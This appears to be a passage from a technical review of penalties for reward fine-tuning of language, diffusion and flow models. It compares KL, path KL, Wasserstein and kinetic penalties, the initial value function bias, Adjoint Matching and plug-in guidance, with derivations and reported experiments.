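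The distance from the base model doesn't fully determine the result either. Some developers periodically replace the base model in the penalty with the current model. In theory, k rounds with penalty weight λ give the same optimum as a single run with weight λ/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found about the same learned reward with and without these resets, but a significantly higher true reward with them. It attributes the difference to the path taken during training, which an analysis of the optimum doesn't cover.

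### Reward errors under a transport penalty

A Wasserstein penalty limits a different set of errors. If the learned reward has a slope of at most L, the proximal map moves no sample further than L/λ and raises no sample's reward by more than L²/λ. These bounds don't depend on the base model's tails. Even if the base distribution is heavy-tailed and the reward is x itself, the Wasserstein optimum shifts every sample by 1/λ.

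Similarly, if the slope of the learned reward's error is at most ℓ, the gain in learned reward overstates the gain in true reward by at most ℓ·W2. Gradual errors, such as a mild preference for brighter pictures, do limited harm when W2 is small. The bound is weak for steep errors, and learned rewards can change sharply in response to changes that a person would hardly notice.

Suppose the reward is flat except for a false bonus of 5 on one set of outputs, and λ = 1. Under the Wasserstein penalty, a sample within √10 (about 3.2) units of the set moves into it. Under the KL penalty, the bonus multiplies the odds of the set by e⁵ (about 148), regardless of how far away the set is.

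If the set has a base probability of one in a billion but lies within 0.1 of every ordinary output, its share of outputs rises to about one in seven million at the KL optimum and to 100 per cent at the Wasserstein optimum. If the set instead makes up a tenth of the base model's outputs and lies ten units from the rest, its share rises to 94 per cent at the KL optimum and stays at 10 per cent at the Wasserstein optimum.

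A KL penalty thus limits the effect of moderate errors on outputs that the base model almost never produces, and a Wasserstein penalty limits the effect of errors far from most samples. These conclusions are based on the formulas for the optima. Zhang and colleagues mention Wasserstein distances only as possible future work on heavy-tailed rewards.

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning on one task can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The inequalities above don't rule this out, because a KL measured on the new task's prompts implies nothing about other prompts. Only experiments can establish a link between that KL and forgetting.

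In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, then measured performance on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept far more of their earlier abilities.

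To find out why in a simpler setting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-layer network to classify pictures of clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones. For a picture of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct label. They then fine-tuned the network only on the digits and measured how much worse it got at classifying clothes.

The forward KL from the base model, measured on the digits, predicted forgetting best. A quadratic function of this KL explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The reverse KL explained 93 per cent, total variation (the largest change in the probability of any event) 80 per cent, and several measures of how much the network's weights changed at most 58 per cent. For the language models, the forward KL explained 71 per cent.

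To go beyond correlation, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its base in KL, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore came from the distribution the network learned, and supervised training on the right data could match it.

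They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its use of the model's own outputs, which keeps each update close to what the model already does. For right-or-wrong rewards, they prove that idealised training converges to the correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. If the model can represent every distribution, this policy is the filtered model described earlier. However, the equations of Sinha, Elango and Liu suggest that ordinary gradient steps widen the gap between the probabilities of two correct answers instead of keeping their ratio from the base model.

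Later work confirms that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but disputes the role of KL. In *Retaining by Doing*, supervised fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions raised accuracy on those questions by 11.1 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the questions by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty barely changed forgetting, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions.

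The paper agrees that training on the model's own outputs is what matters, and finds that refreshing them once per pass through the data is often enough. But the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in its experiments.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found a case in which a reinforcement-learning model had a larger forward KL than a supervised one, yet forgot less. They suggest that forgetting depends more on the network's internal parts than on KL. The reinforcement-learning model still used about 68 per cent of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that the base model used for the task, and the supervised model used 52 per cent.

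This is weaker evidence against *RL's Razor* than it looks. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the old tasks, but Shenfeld and colleagues' claim is about KL on the new task. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also studied only one model, and they started reinforcement learning from the supervised model instead of the base model.

Supervised fine-tuning does not always cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, either. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen3 student and a Gemma 3 student on answers written by a larger Qwen3 model. The Qwen3 student forgot much less than the Gemma 3 student, and on one difficult science benchmark outside its training data it beat the models trained by reinforcement learning. This fits an explanation based on distance from the base model, since models in the same family tend to write answers that the student might have given anyway.

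Shenfeld and colleagues did not include a transport cost among the predictors they compared, so their results do not show whether the Wasserstein distance would predict forgetting as well as KL does.

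## KL divergence between sampling paths, and when it misses the tilted distribution

The KL divergences so far compare distributions of finished outputs. Fine-tuning methods for diffusion models usually penalise the path KL instead, which compares distributions of whole sampling trajectories, from the initial noise to the final image. The path KL is easy to estimate, and it is never smaller than the KL divergence between the final images, or endpoint KL. But the best model under a path KL penalty may not produce the tilted distribution, depending on how much noise the sampler adds along the way.

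### Why the endpoint KL is hard to compute

For a language model, the path KL and the endpoint KL are the same number, because the sampling path is the text itself.

A diffusion sampler discards its intermediate states. Many noisy trajectories can end at the same image, and the density of that image is an integral over all of them. Evaluating this integral for a real image model takes far too much computation.

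Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, consider the endpoint KL the more natural way to compare models when combining several of them, because only the final images matter. They derive a formula that computes it from the two models' scores (the gradients of log pₜ). The formula requires each network to give the true score of some data distribution at every noise level. A well-trained base model comes close to this, but a network may not during fine-tuning, so the paper uses the path KL for reward fine-tuning.

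### Girsanov's formula

The base sampler is dx = b(x, t) dt + σ(t) dB, where the drift b is the velocity field plus the term that offsets the noise. Fine-tuning changes the drift to b + Δ but not the noise level σ.

Consider a short step of length h from a point x. Under the base model, the next state has a normal distribution with mean x + bh and variance σ²h in each coordinate. Under the fine-tuned model, the mean is x + (b + Δ)h and the variance is the same. Shifting a normal distribution by m gives a KL divergence of m² divided by twice the variance, so this step contributes

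‖Δh‖²/(2σ²h) = ‖Δ‖²h/(2σ²)

By the chain rule, the contributions of all steps add up. As the steps shrink, the sum becomes an integral:

path KL = KL(q₀‖p₀) + E_q ∫ ‖Δ(xₜ, t)‖²/(2σ(t)²) dt

Here q₀ and p₀ are the distributions of the initial noise, and the average is over trajectories of the fine-tuned model. In continuous time, the formula follows from Girsanov's theorem. If both models start from the same noise distribution, the first term is zero. To estimate the rest, one runs the fine-tuned sampler, evaluates both networks at each step, and sums the squared differences between their drifts.

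Because σ² is in the denominator, the same change in drift has a larger penalty when the sampler adds less noise. A drift change of size 1 along the whole path adds 0.5 nats at σ = 1 and 50 nats at σ = 0.1. At σ = 0 any change makes the path KL infinite, but Mammadov and colleagues show that a suitably rescaled version approaches a transport cost as σ goes to 0.

### The gap between path and endpoint

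The chain rule also applies with the final image x₁ as the first part and the rest of the trajectory as the second:

path KL = KL(q(x₁)‖p(x₁)) + E_q[KL(q(path | x₁)‖p(path | x₁))]

The last term can't be negative, so the path KL is at least the endpoint KL. The two are equal only when both models have the same distribution over the trajectories that lead to each image. These conditional distributions are called bridges.

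If fine-tuning can change the distribution of the initial noise as well as the drift, maximising the expected reward minus λ times the path KL is the ordinary KL problem with whole trajectories as the outputs. The solution multiplies the base probability of each trajectory by exp(r(x₁)/λ) and normalises. All trajectories that end at the same image get the same factor, so the bridges do not change, and the final images follow the tilted distribution exactly. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves both properties.

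In practice, samplers usually draw the initial noise from a fixed normal distribution, and fine-tuning changes only the drift. This restriction causes the error.

### The initial value function bias

With a fixed noise distribution, the problem splits into a separate one for each starting point x₀. Each solution is a tilt with its own normalising constant:

q\*(path | x₀) = p(path | x₀) exp(r(x₁)/λ − V(x₀)), where V(x₀) = log E_p[exp(r(x₁)/λ) | x₀]

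V is called the value function. Multiplied by λ, it is the highest expected reward minus penalty that the sampler can reach from x₀. Averaging over the starting noise gives the distribution of final images:

q\*(x₁) = p(x₁) exp(r(x₁)/λ) E_p[exp(−V(x₀)) | x₁]

Together, the first two factors give the tilted distribution. The third is smaller for images that tend to come from promising starting points, and it causes what Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the initial value function bias. They note that earlier methods penalised the path KL without working out how the resulting model relates to the tilted distribution.

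In the earlier example of outputs A and B, with λ = 1, suppose the sampler starts from one of two equally likely noise values. The first leads to A 90 per cent of the time and the second only 10 per cent of the time. Tilting each case separately raises these figures to 96 and 23 per cent, for an average of 60 per cent. The true tilted distribution gives A a probability of 73 per cent. The sampler falls short because the noise distribution is fixed, so it cannot start from the first noise value more often.

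### A scalar case

Suppose the initial noise x₀ and the output x₁ are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is c. Given x₀, the output then has mean cx₀ and variance 1 − c². Let the reward be gx. Tilting a normal distribution by a linear reward shifts it by its variance times g/λ, so each conditional distribution moves by

(1 − c²)g/λ

The shift is the same for every x₀, so the whole output distribution moves by this amount. The tilted distribution moves by g/λ. If c = 0, the two shifts are equal. If c² = 0.5, the path KL penalty gives half the shift of the tilted distribution. If c = 1, the noise fully determines the output, and the output distribution does not move, however large the reward.

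In this example, multiplying λ by 1 − c² would correct the error. That doesn't work for an output with several features, because c differs between them. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, derive the correlation between noise and output for a normal base distribution and any noise schedule. For the straight-line mixture of noise and data, a constant noise level σ and a feature with standard deviation s, their integral works out to

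c² = exp(−πσ²/(2s))

The starting noise therefore has the most influence on the features that vary most. In the earlier image model, the two features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. If g, λ and σ are all 1, the tilt shifts the features by 4 and 0.01. Under the path KL penalty, the first shifts by only about 2.2, because c² is 0.46, while the second still shifts by 0.01. Reducing λ enough to restore the first shift would make the second too large.

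### Tilting the initial noise

Uehara and colleagues correct the bias by fine-tuning the noise distribution too. The optimal noise density is the original density multiplied by exp(V(x₀)) and normalized, which cancels the unwanted factor exp(−V(x₀)). In the scalar case, this shifts the noise by cg/λ. The output shifts by c times that amount, which adds c²g/λ and brings the total to g/λ. At c = 1, the entire change comes from the noise, as in the method of Shin and colleagues.

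The tilted noise may have several peaks, so a normal distribution with an adjustable mean can fit it badly. Uehara and colleagues train a second diffusion model to produce it. Their algorithm, ELEGANT, has three stages:

1. It generates images from the base model and trains a network to predict the reward from the starting noise, as an estimate of the value function.
2. It trains the second diffusion model to sample noise in proportion to the tilted density.
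3. It fine-tunes the original model with a path KL penalty, starting from the new noise.

For small λ, the exponentials in the value function become numerically unstable, so the paper recommends predicting the reward itself. This is accurate if the starting noise affects the average reward but not its spread.

One test of ELEGANT used short DNA sequences, with measured binding to a human protein as the true reward. Training with neither a KL penalty nor a new noise distribution brought the learned reward to 1.0 but the true reward to only 0.76. A standard reinforcement-learning method with a KL penalty reached a true reward of 0.84, and ELEGANT reached 0.88 at nearly the same learned reward. On fluorescent proteins, ELEGANT scored 0.98 with a path KL of 32, while reinforcement learning scored 0.96 with a path KL of 95. No run combined ELEGANT's penalty and training method with the original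 noise distribution, so the experiments do not show how much of the gain came from tilting the noise.

*Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) also arrives at this form for the optimal noise and extends the approach to other f-divergences by transforming the reward. *Time-Reversed BSDEs for Accurate Gradient Estimation in Diffusion Models* (2026) adjusts the mean and variance of normal noise together with the drift. In a one-dimensional test with two peaks, this method outperformed Adjoint Matching, the algorithm of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, when the tilt was strong. But a normal distribution can't represent tilted noise with several peaks, so the method is not exact in general.

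### The memoryless schedule

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that learning the noise distribution only moves the difficulty into an auxiliary model. Their own solution makes the output independent of the starting noise. V(x₀) is then the same for every x₀, the unwanted factor is a constant, and rescaling removes it. They call a noise schedule with this property memoryless. For the straight-line mixture, the schedule they use is

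σ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t

The noise level is infinite at the start, about 14 at t = 0.01, 1.4 halfway through, and zero at the end. The early noise is strong enough to erase any trace of the starting point, and it fades later so that the image can settle.

*Weighted Adjoint Matching* explains this formula by comparing the sampler with a process that gradually mixes fresh noise into a finished image until nothing of the image is left. When the sampler uses this noise level, its trajectories have the same distribution as the noising trajectories run backwards. The noising process ends in noise that is independent of the image, so the sampler's start is independent of its end.

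Some other schedules are memoryless too, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that developers must fine-tune with this one if they want to switch to a different noise level afterwards. The optimum keeps the base model's bridges, the trajectories that lead to each image, and under this schedule those are noising trajectories run in reverse. The fine-tuned sampler therefore exactly reverses the process of adding noise to samples from the tilted distribution. Its velocity field is the one that ordinary flow training on tilted data would have produced, so it gives the tilted distribution with any amount of sampling noise, including none.

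With this schedule, the drift is 2v(x, t) − x/t, so a change in the velocity field changes the drift by twice as much. Girsanov's formula becomes

path KL = E_q ∫ (t/(1 − t)) ‖v_new(xₜ, t) − v_base(xₜ, t)‖² dt

The same change in velocity thus counts 81 times as much at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1.

No sampler can use infinite noise, so real implementations are only approximately memoryless. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues shift the schedule slightly to avoid dividing by zero, and Beyler and Bach evaluate the problematic terms one step later. The resulting error is usually small. If a sampler adds no noise before t = 1/40 and follows the schedule after that, c² is about 0.0007 for a feature with standard deviation 1 and 0.06 for a feature with standard deviation 10. In the second case, the model would fall about 6 per cent short of the correct shift.

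### Training with Adjoint Matching

Removing the bias fixes the target, but the developer still has to find the optimal drift. It changes the base drift by

Δ\*(x, t) = σ(t)² ∇ log E_p[exp(r(x₁)/λ) | xₜ = x]

This pushes the sampler toward states from which the base model produces high-reward images. Uehara and colleagues warn against adding the reward's own gradient to the drift at every step, because the value of a half-finished image depends on the finished image it will become.

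Computing this average for every state would take too much computation, so Adjoint Matching turns the problem into a regression. It samples trajectories from the current model with the memoryless schedule and computes ∇r(x₁)/λ at each final image. It then carries this gradient back along the trajectory using the derivatives of the base model's drift. This gives a vector a(t) at each time, and the algorithm trains the network by least squares to make its change in drift match σ(t)²a(t).

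Differentiating directly through the fine-tuned sampler would add terms that come from the derivatives of the correction. These terms average to zero at the optimum, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues drop them to reduce computation and random error. They prove that the gradient of the loss still vanishes only at the optimal drift. Beyler and Bach add that this holds when the drift can vary freely, but a network with a finite number of weights can get stuck elsewhere.

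Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the algorithm on a text-to-image flow model, using ImageReward, a learned preference score, as the reward. They evaluated the results with a different preference score (HPS) and a measure of diversity among images for the same prompt. The strongest competitor, DRaFT-1, follows the reward gradient through the last sampling step and has no KL penalty.

| Images sampled without noise | HPS | Diversity |
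|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DRaFT-1 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 0.001 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 0.00008 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

At about the same HPS, Adjoint Matching kept considerably more diversity. But every method in this comparison used the memoryless schedule during training, so the results support the algorithm and the penalty rather than the schedule. Support for the schedule comes from the proof and from a one-dimensional experiment in which constant noise levels gave the wrong distribution and the memoryless schedule gave the right one.

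### The opposite bias in plug-in guidance

Dandapanthula and Boffi work out the initial value function bias for a quadratic reward, r(x) = −‖x − a‖², where a is the best possible output. For a one-dimensional base distribution with mean 0 and variance s², write k = s²/λ and w = 1 − c². The path KL optimum moves the mean a fraction 2kw/(1 + 2kw) of the way to a, and its variance is

s²(1 + 2kw²)/(1 + 2kw)²

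When w = 1, the result is the exact tilt. For any smaller w, the mean moves too little and the variance stays too large, and no change in λ corrects both. With k = 1 and c² = 0.5, halving λ moves the mean by the right amount but reduces the variance to 0.22, when it should be 0.33.

Dandapanthula and Boffi mainly study an error in the other direction, which arises in reward guidance. Reward guidance leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a correction to the drift during sampling. The ideal correction again depends on the average of exp(r(x₁)/λ) over everything the base model might produce from the current state. In practice, developers estimate this average from a few simulated completions, often only one, a method called plug-in guidance.

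With a single completion, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving the plain reward gradient ∇r/λ at that completion. Averaged over completions, this plug-in correction is too strong early in sampling, because the ideal correction is weaker while the outcome is still uncertain.

For s² = 1 and λ = 1, the formulas give these results:

| | Movement of the mean toward a | Variance |
|---|---|---|
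| Base model | 0% | 1 |
| Path KL optimum, c² = 0.5 | 50% | 0.38 |
| Exact tilt | 67% | 0.33 |
| Plug-in guidance, one completion | 108% | 0.14 |

Plug-in guidance overshoots the best output and removes most of the variety. Dandapanthula and Boffi conclude that reward hacking can arise from this approximation alone, even with a simple, error-free reward. Adding completions helps only slowly, because the outputs with k completions differ from those with one by at most a constant times √(log k). A large correction therefore requires exponentially many completions.

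Because the two biases have opposite signs, a sampler that isn't memoryless partly offsets the plug-in error, but no practical schedule makes them cancel. Dandapanthula and Boffi instead replace λ at each step with λ plus twice the remaining variance of the output given the current state. This correction is exact when the base distribution is normal with the same variance in every direction. For real models, the variance becomes a setting to tune.

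They tried this on FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter image generator, with blueness as one of the rewards. Ordinary plug-in guidance removed the orange from a fox's fur, while the damped version turned the background and the fox's sweater blue but left the fur orange. In their examples, damping with one completion matched or beat eight completions without it. The evidence for these results is mostly visual.

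Plug-in guidance can also fail to shift probability between modes, and damping doesn't correct this. Suppose the base model has two equal peaks, at −μ and μ, and the reward is −R for negative outputs and 0 for the rest. The exact tilt gives positive outputs a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−R/λ)), which approaches 1 as R grows. Plug-in guidance leaves it at one half for any finite number of completions, because the reward is flat almost everywhere and has no gradient to follow. Generating n guided samples and keeping the best raises the probability to 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. Plug-in guidance is meant to sample from the KL optimum, but in this example it behaves more like a Wasserstein penalty, which also leaves the probabilities of distant peaks as they were in the base model.

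### A penalty that changes over time

All these corrections are designed to reach the tilted distribution. In *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, Beyler and Bach question whether it is the right target. They use a two-dimensional base distribution with two equally likely peaks, at (−m, 0) and (m, 0). The variance in each direction is 0.25 for the first peak and 0.5 for the second. The reward is −x₂²/2, where x₂ is the vertical coordinate, so both peaks are centred where the reward is highest.

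Even so, tilting favours the narrow peak, because more of the wide peak's samples lie far from the horizontal axis. The ratio of their shares becomes

√((λ + 0.5)/(λ + 0.25))

The split is about 52 to 48 at λ = 1 and approaches 59 to 41 as λ approaches zero. It doesn't depend on the distance 2m between the peaks. A developer who wanted samples closer to the axis also gets a different mix of the two kinds.

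To avoid this, Beyler and Bach rely on the order in which diffusion models form an image. Outlines and other coarse features appear early in sampling, and details appear late. They multiply the cost of changing the drift by a weight w(t) that is higher early on:

penalty = E_q ∫ w(t) ‖Δ(xₜ, t)‖²/(2σ(t)²) dt

The training algorithm is the same as in Adjoint Matching except that it divides the regression target by w(t), which adds no computation. The penalty is a sum of KL divergences over parts of the path. For example, if w is 1 + w₀ before a time tₛ and 1 afterwards, the penalty equals the KL divergence over the whole path plus w₀ times the KL divergence over the path up to tₛ.

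The optimum for this two-level weight follows from the earlier derivation. After tₛ, the sampler follows the usual tilt from whatever state it has reached. The distribution of states at tₛ is the base distribution multiplied by exp(V/(1 + w₀)), whereas an ordinary path KL penalty would multiply it by exp(V). If w₀ is very large, the states at tₛ keep their base distribution, as the initial noise did. The method thus deliberately brings back the initial value function bias, but the starting point is now a half-formed image.

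The two-feature example shows what this changes. With tₛ = 0.5, a very large w₀ and reward gx, a feature with standard deviation s shifts by

(s²/(1 + s²)) g/λ

At g = λ = 1, the feature with standard deviation 2 moves by 0.8 instead of 4, while the one with standard deviation 0.1 still moves by 0.01. No feature can move by more than g/λ, the shift every feature gets under the Wasserstein penalty. The weighted penalty therefore acts almost like a transport cost on coarse features and almost like the KL penalty on fine ones.

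In experiments on the two-peak distribution with m = 2, ordinary Adjoint Matching split samples less evenly between the peaks as the reward rose, as predicted. At high rewards the split was more uneven than the theory predicts. With w set to 100,000 before tₛ, the reward rose without changing the split when tₛ was 0.5 or later. At tₛ = 0.25 the result was close to that of ordinary Adjoint Matching, because the two peaks had not yet separated and samples could still switch between them.

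Beyler and Bach also fine-tuned a model of handwritten digits to produce brighter images. They generated 50,000 digits from each fine-tuned model and sorted them with a classifier.

| | Brightness | Zeros | Ones | Eights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.140 | 10.2% | 9.9% | 10.1% |
| Adjoint Matching | 0.176 | 18.0% | 3.4% | 13.1% |
| Weighted, tₛ = 0.25 | 0.181 | 12.0% | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Weighted, tₛ = 0.45 | 0.180 | 10.5% | 9.1% | 12.4% |

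A handwritten 1 has few white pixels, so the tilt makes ones rare. The weighted method with the later cut-off reached slightly higher brightness and kept the digits close to their original proportions. With a reward for darkness instead, Adjoint Matching raised ones to 19.6 per cent and cut zeros to 5.3 per cent, while the weighted method kept both near 10 per cent.

The developer has to choose tₛ based on which features should stay the same. In a test with four peaks at the corners of a wide rectangle, the reward increased toward the upper right. A cut-off at 0.6 preserved the balance between left and right, but samples still collapsed from the lower peaks to the upper ones, because the vertical gap was half the horizontal one and the model therefore determined vertical position later. Cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.8 preserved all four peaks. If the reward can only rise if coarse features change,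 such as which objects are in the picture, a high early weight would prevent the improvement.

Holding the coarse features fixed also forces the details to change more to reach the same reward. In the digit experiment, λ was 0.1 for Adjoint Matching but only about 0.0044 for the weighted method with the later cut-off, so its penalty on late changes was more than twenty times weaker. Beyler and Bach show sample images but measure only brightness and the mix of digits, not how realistic the brighter digits are.

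## Kinetic penalties on deterministic flows

Many current image generators add no noise during sampling. A path KL penalty doesn't work for these generators because any change to the velocity along a trajectory makes the penalty infinite. The usual replacement is the kinetic penalty, which adds up the squared difference between the fine-tuned and base velocities. It is a transport cost, so its optimum is generally not the tilted distribution.

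### Removing the noise from the path KL

When a sampler adds noise, the base model could produce any trajectory of the fine-tuned model through an unlikely sequence of noise samples, and the path KL measures how unlikely. Without noise, the base model follows exactly one trajectory from each starting point. A fine-tuned model that leaves this trajectory follows a path the base model never takes, so the path KL is infinite even if the final images barely change. For example, shifting a standard normal output by 0.01 gives an endpoint KL of only 0.00005 nats.

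Girsanov's formula suggests a replacement. The path KL is an integral of ‖Δ‖²/(2σ²), where Δ is the change in drift, so multiplying it by σ² gives a quantity that stays finite at σ = 0. The objective becomes

E[r(x₁)] − (λ/2) E ∫ ‖v_new(xₜ, t) − v_base(xₜ, t)‖² dt

where the average is over the starting noise and the integral follows the fine-tuned trajectory. Half a squared velocity is the kinetic energy of a unit mass, hence the name. As with the Wasserstein penalty, λ is now reward per squared distance, so its values aren't comparable with those for a KL penalty.

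Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) fine-tune an image generator with this objective in *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment*. They call it "relaxed" because they use it as a practical substitute for the KL-regularised objective.

### The optimal correction

Write u for the correction v_new − v_base, and let J(x, t) be the best achievable reward minus remaining penalty for a sampler that is at x at time t. Over a short step of length h, the sampler pays for its correction and arrives at a new state:

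J(x, t) = max over u of { J(x + (v_base + u)h, t + h) − (λ/2)‖u‖²h }

Expanding J to first order in h and cancelling J(x, t) leaves

∂J/∂t + v_base·∇J + max over u of { u·∇J − (λ/2)‖u‖² } = 0

The expression in braces is quadratic in u and has its maximum at

u\* = ∇J/λ

Substituting this gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation

∂J/∂t + v_base·∇J + ‖∇J‖²/(2λ) = 0, with J(x, 1) = r(x)

The best correction therefore points in the direction that increases the value of the current state fastest. The proximal map has a similar form, but uses the gradient of the reward instead of the gradient of J.

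Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Flow*, use the same objective to steer a generator during sampling, without retraining it. They show that along an optimal trajectory, ∇J is the reward gradient at the final image multiplied by the transpose of a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final image with respect to the current state. If λ is large, the optimal trajectory stays close to the base model's, so the base model's trajectory can be used instead, with an error in u that shrinks in proportion to 1/λ².

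The corresponding correction under a path KL penalty requires an average of exp(r/λ) over every image the sampler might reach from its current state. Mammadov and colleagues point out that a few high-reward samples can dominate this average. A deterministic sampler reaches only one image from each state, so it doesn't need an average. But the formula that expresses the value function as an average over the base model no longer applies, so an algorithm has to solve the HJB equation another way.

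### A transport cost built from the base flow

Suppose first that the base velocity is zero everywhere. The kinetic penalty for moving a sample from x to y in one unit of time is then smallest along a straight line at constant speed, because detours and changes of speed increase the average squared velocity. This minimum penalty is ½‖y − x‖². Its smallest average over all couplings of two distributions is ½W2², a result known as the Benamou–Brenier formula.

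With a real base model, only departures from its velocity field count. The cost of taking starting noise x to image y is

c(x, y) = the minimum of ½ ∫ ‖dxₜ/dt − v_base(xₜ, t)‖² dt over all paths from x to y

The cost is zero when y is the image that the base model generates from x. Chen, Georgiou and Pavon studied this problem as optimal transport with a prior, where the prior is the motion without intervention. They formulated and solved it in *On the relation between optimal transport and Schrödinger bridges* (2014), and treated linear dynamics in *Optimal transport over a linear dynamical system* (2015).

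Mammadov and colleagues apply this cost to fine-tuning in a method called Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps (WTF). They prove that maximising reward minus the kinetic penalty is equivalent to maximising

E_q[r(y)] − λ × the minimum of E[c(x, y)] over all couplings of the starting noise x with y from q

As with the Wasserstein penalty, the problem can be solved separately for each sample. Each noise vector x goes to the y that maximizes r(y) − λc(x, y).

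They also explain why they don't use the plain Wasserstein distance. Its optimum is a map from base images to new images, which has to run after the base model, making the generator two-stage. Measuring W2 from the starting noise would avoid the second stage, but the penalty would then ignore the base model. The kinetic penalty produces a single new velocity field that replaces the old one.

The kinetic penalty for a change can be much smaller than the distance between the images suggests. If the base model's images form two clusters, some noise vectors lie close to the boundary between vectors that lead to one cluster and vectors that lead to the other. A small early push moves such a vector across the boundary, and the base flow then carries it to the other cluster with no further penalty. The kinetic penalty therefore discourages movement between distant clusters less reliably than the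 Wasserstein penalty does.

### The zero-noise limit

The link between the path KL and transport goes back to a problem Erwin Schrödinger posed in 1931. He asked how a large cloud of diffusing particles most likely evolved between two times, given its distribution at each. The answer is now called a Schrödinger bridge. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes it as the least energetic change of drift that steers the random motion from the first distribution to the second.

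In fine-tuning with a path KL penalty, the reward depends only on the final images, so the best sampler for any given distribution of images is the one that reaches it with the smallest path KL. Mammadov and colleagues show that the penalty therefore acts on the final images as a Schrödinger bridge cost, measured from the starting noise. Using proofs by Chen, Georgiou and Pavon, they also show that σ² times this cost approaches the kinetic transport cost as the noise level σ goes to zero. *Optimal mass transport over bridges* (2015) reports simulations in which the noisy solutions converge to the noiseless one.

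The scalar example from the path KL analysis shows the limit at work. There, a sampler with constant noise σ shifted a normal output with standard deviation s by (1 − exp(−πσ²/(2s)))s² times the reward's slope g, divided by the penalty weight. To keep the penalty on a given change of velocity fixed as the noise shrinks, the weight on the path KL has to be λσ². The shift is then

(1 − exp(−πσ²/(2s))) s²g/(λσ²)

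With s, g and λ all equal to 1, this is 0.79 at σ = 1, 1.30 at σ = 0.5 and 1.56 at σ = 0.1. It approaches π/2, or about 1.57, as σ goes to 0.

The kinetic penalty is the opposite extreme from the memoryless schedule. In a deterministic sampler, the starting noise fully determines the final sample, and the penalty becomes a pure transport cost.

### Three penalties on one Gaussian

The base distribution N(0, s²) with reward gx allows an exact comparison of all three penalties. With the straight-line mixture of noise and data, the state at time t has variance

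Cₜ = (1 − t)² + s²t²

Every base trajectory stays a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean as the distribution widens or narrows. A small push at time t therefore changes the final output by s/√Cₜ times its size. The flow magnifies a push at the start tenfold if s is 10 and shrinks it to a tenth if s is 0.1.

The cheapest way to shift the output by m is to push in proportion to this factor, which costs m² divided by twice the integral of s²/Cₜ. Huang, Lin and colleagues calculate that the integral is πs/2, so the cost is m²/(πs). The same shift has a reverse KL of m²/(2s²) and a ½W2² of m²/2. Maximising gm minus λ times each cost gives these shifts:

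- s²g/λ under the KL penalty
- (π/2)sg/λ under the kinetic penalty
- g/λ under the Wasserstein penalty

At g = λ = 1, with the shift in standard deviations in brackets:

| Standard deviation s | KL | Kinetic | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 (0.1) | 0.16 (1.57) | 1 (10) |
| 1 | 1 (1) | 1.57 (1.57) | 1 (1) |
| 10 | 100 (10) | 15.7 (1.57) | 1 (0.1) |

Every feature moves the same distance under the Wasserstein penalty and the same number of standard deviations under the kinetic penalty. Under the KL penalty, features with a large spread move furthest, whether measured in distance or in standard deviations.

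Changes soon look unrealistic in a direction where the base model hardly varies, such as the background brightness of a white digit on black. The kinetic penalty offers some protection because the shift shrinks along with s, but it doesn't shrink relative to s, and small unrealistic changes can add up. Suppose an image has 1,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the reward rises with each at rate 1. At λ = 1, the kinetic optimum moves each feature by only 0.016, but the resulting distribution has a KL divergence of about 1,230 nats from the base model. Someone looking at all the features together could easily tell the two models apart. The KL optimum moves each feature by 0.0001, for a total of 0.05 nats.

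The same arithmetic shows that a small kinetic penalty doesn't guarantee a small KL. For a shift of one normal feature, the ratio of the KL to the kinetic cost is π/(2s), which grows without limit as s shrinks. Liu, Xiao and colleagues derive an exact formula for the endpoint KL that includes the divergence of the correction, which measures how much it spreads or compresses nearby samples. They leave this term out of training because it takes too much computation, and argue from the quality of their images that it probably stays small. They do prove that W2² is at most e^(2L+1) times the integral of the squared correction, where L limits how fast the base velocity changes from place to place.

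They also state that their method approximates the KL-regularised distribution well only when λ is relatively small. Even this limited claim fails in the Gaussian example, where the two shifts differ by a factor of π/(2s) at every λ. If the reward has a single highest point, both optima collapse onto it as λ approaches zero, but they agree there only because neither penalty matters in that limit.

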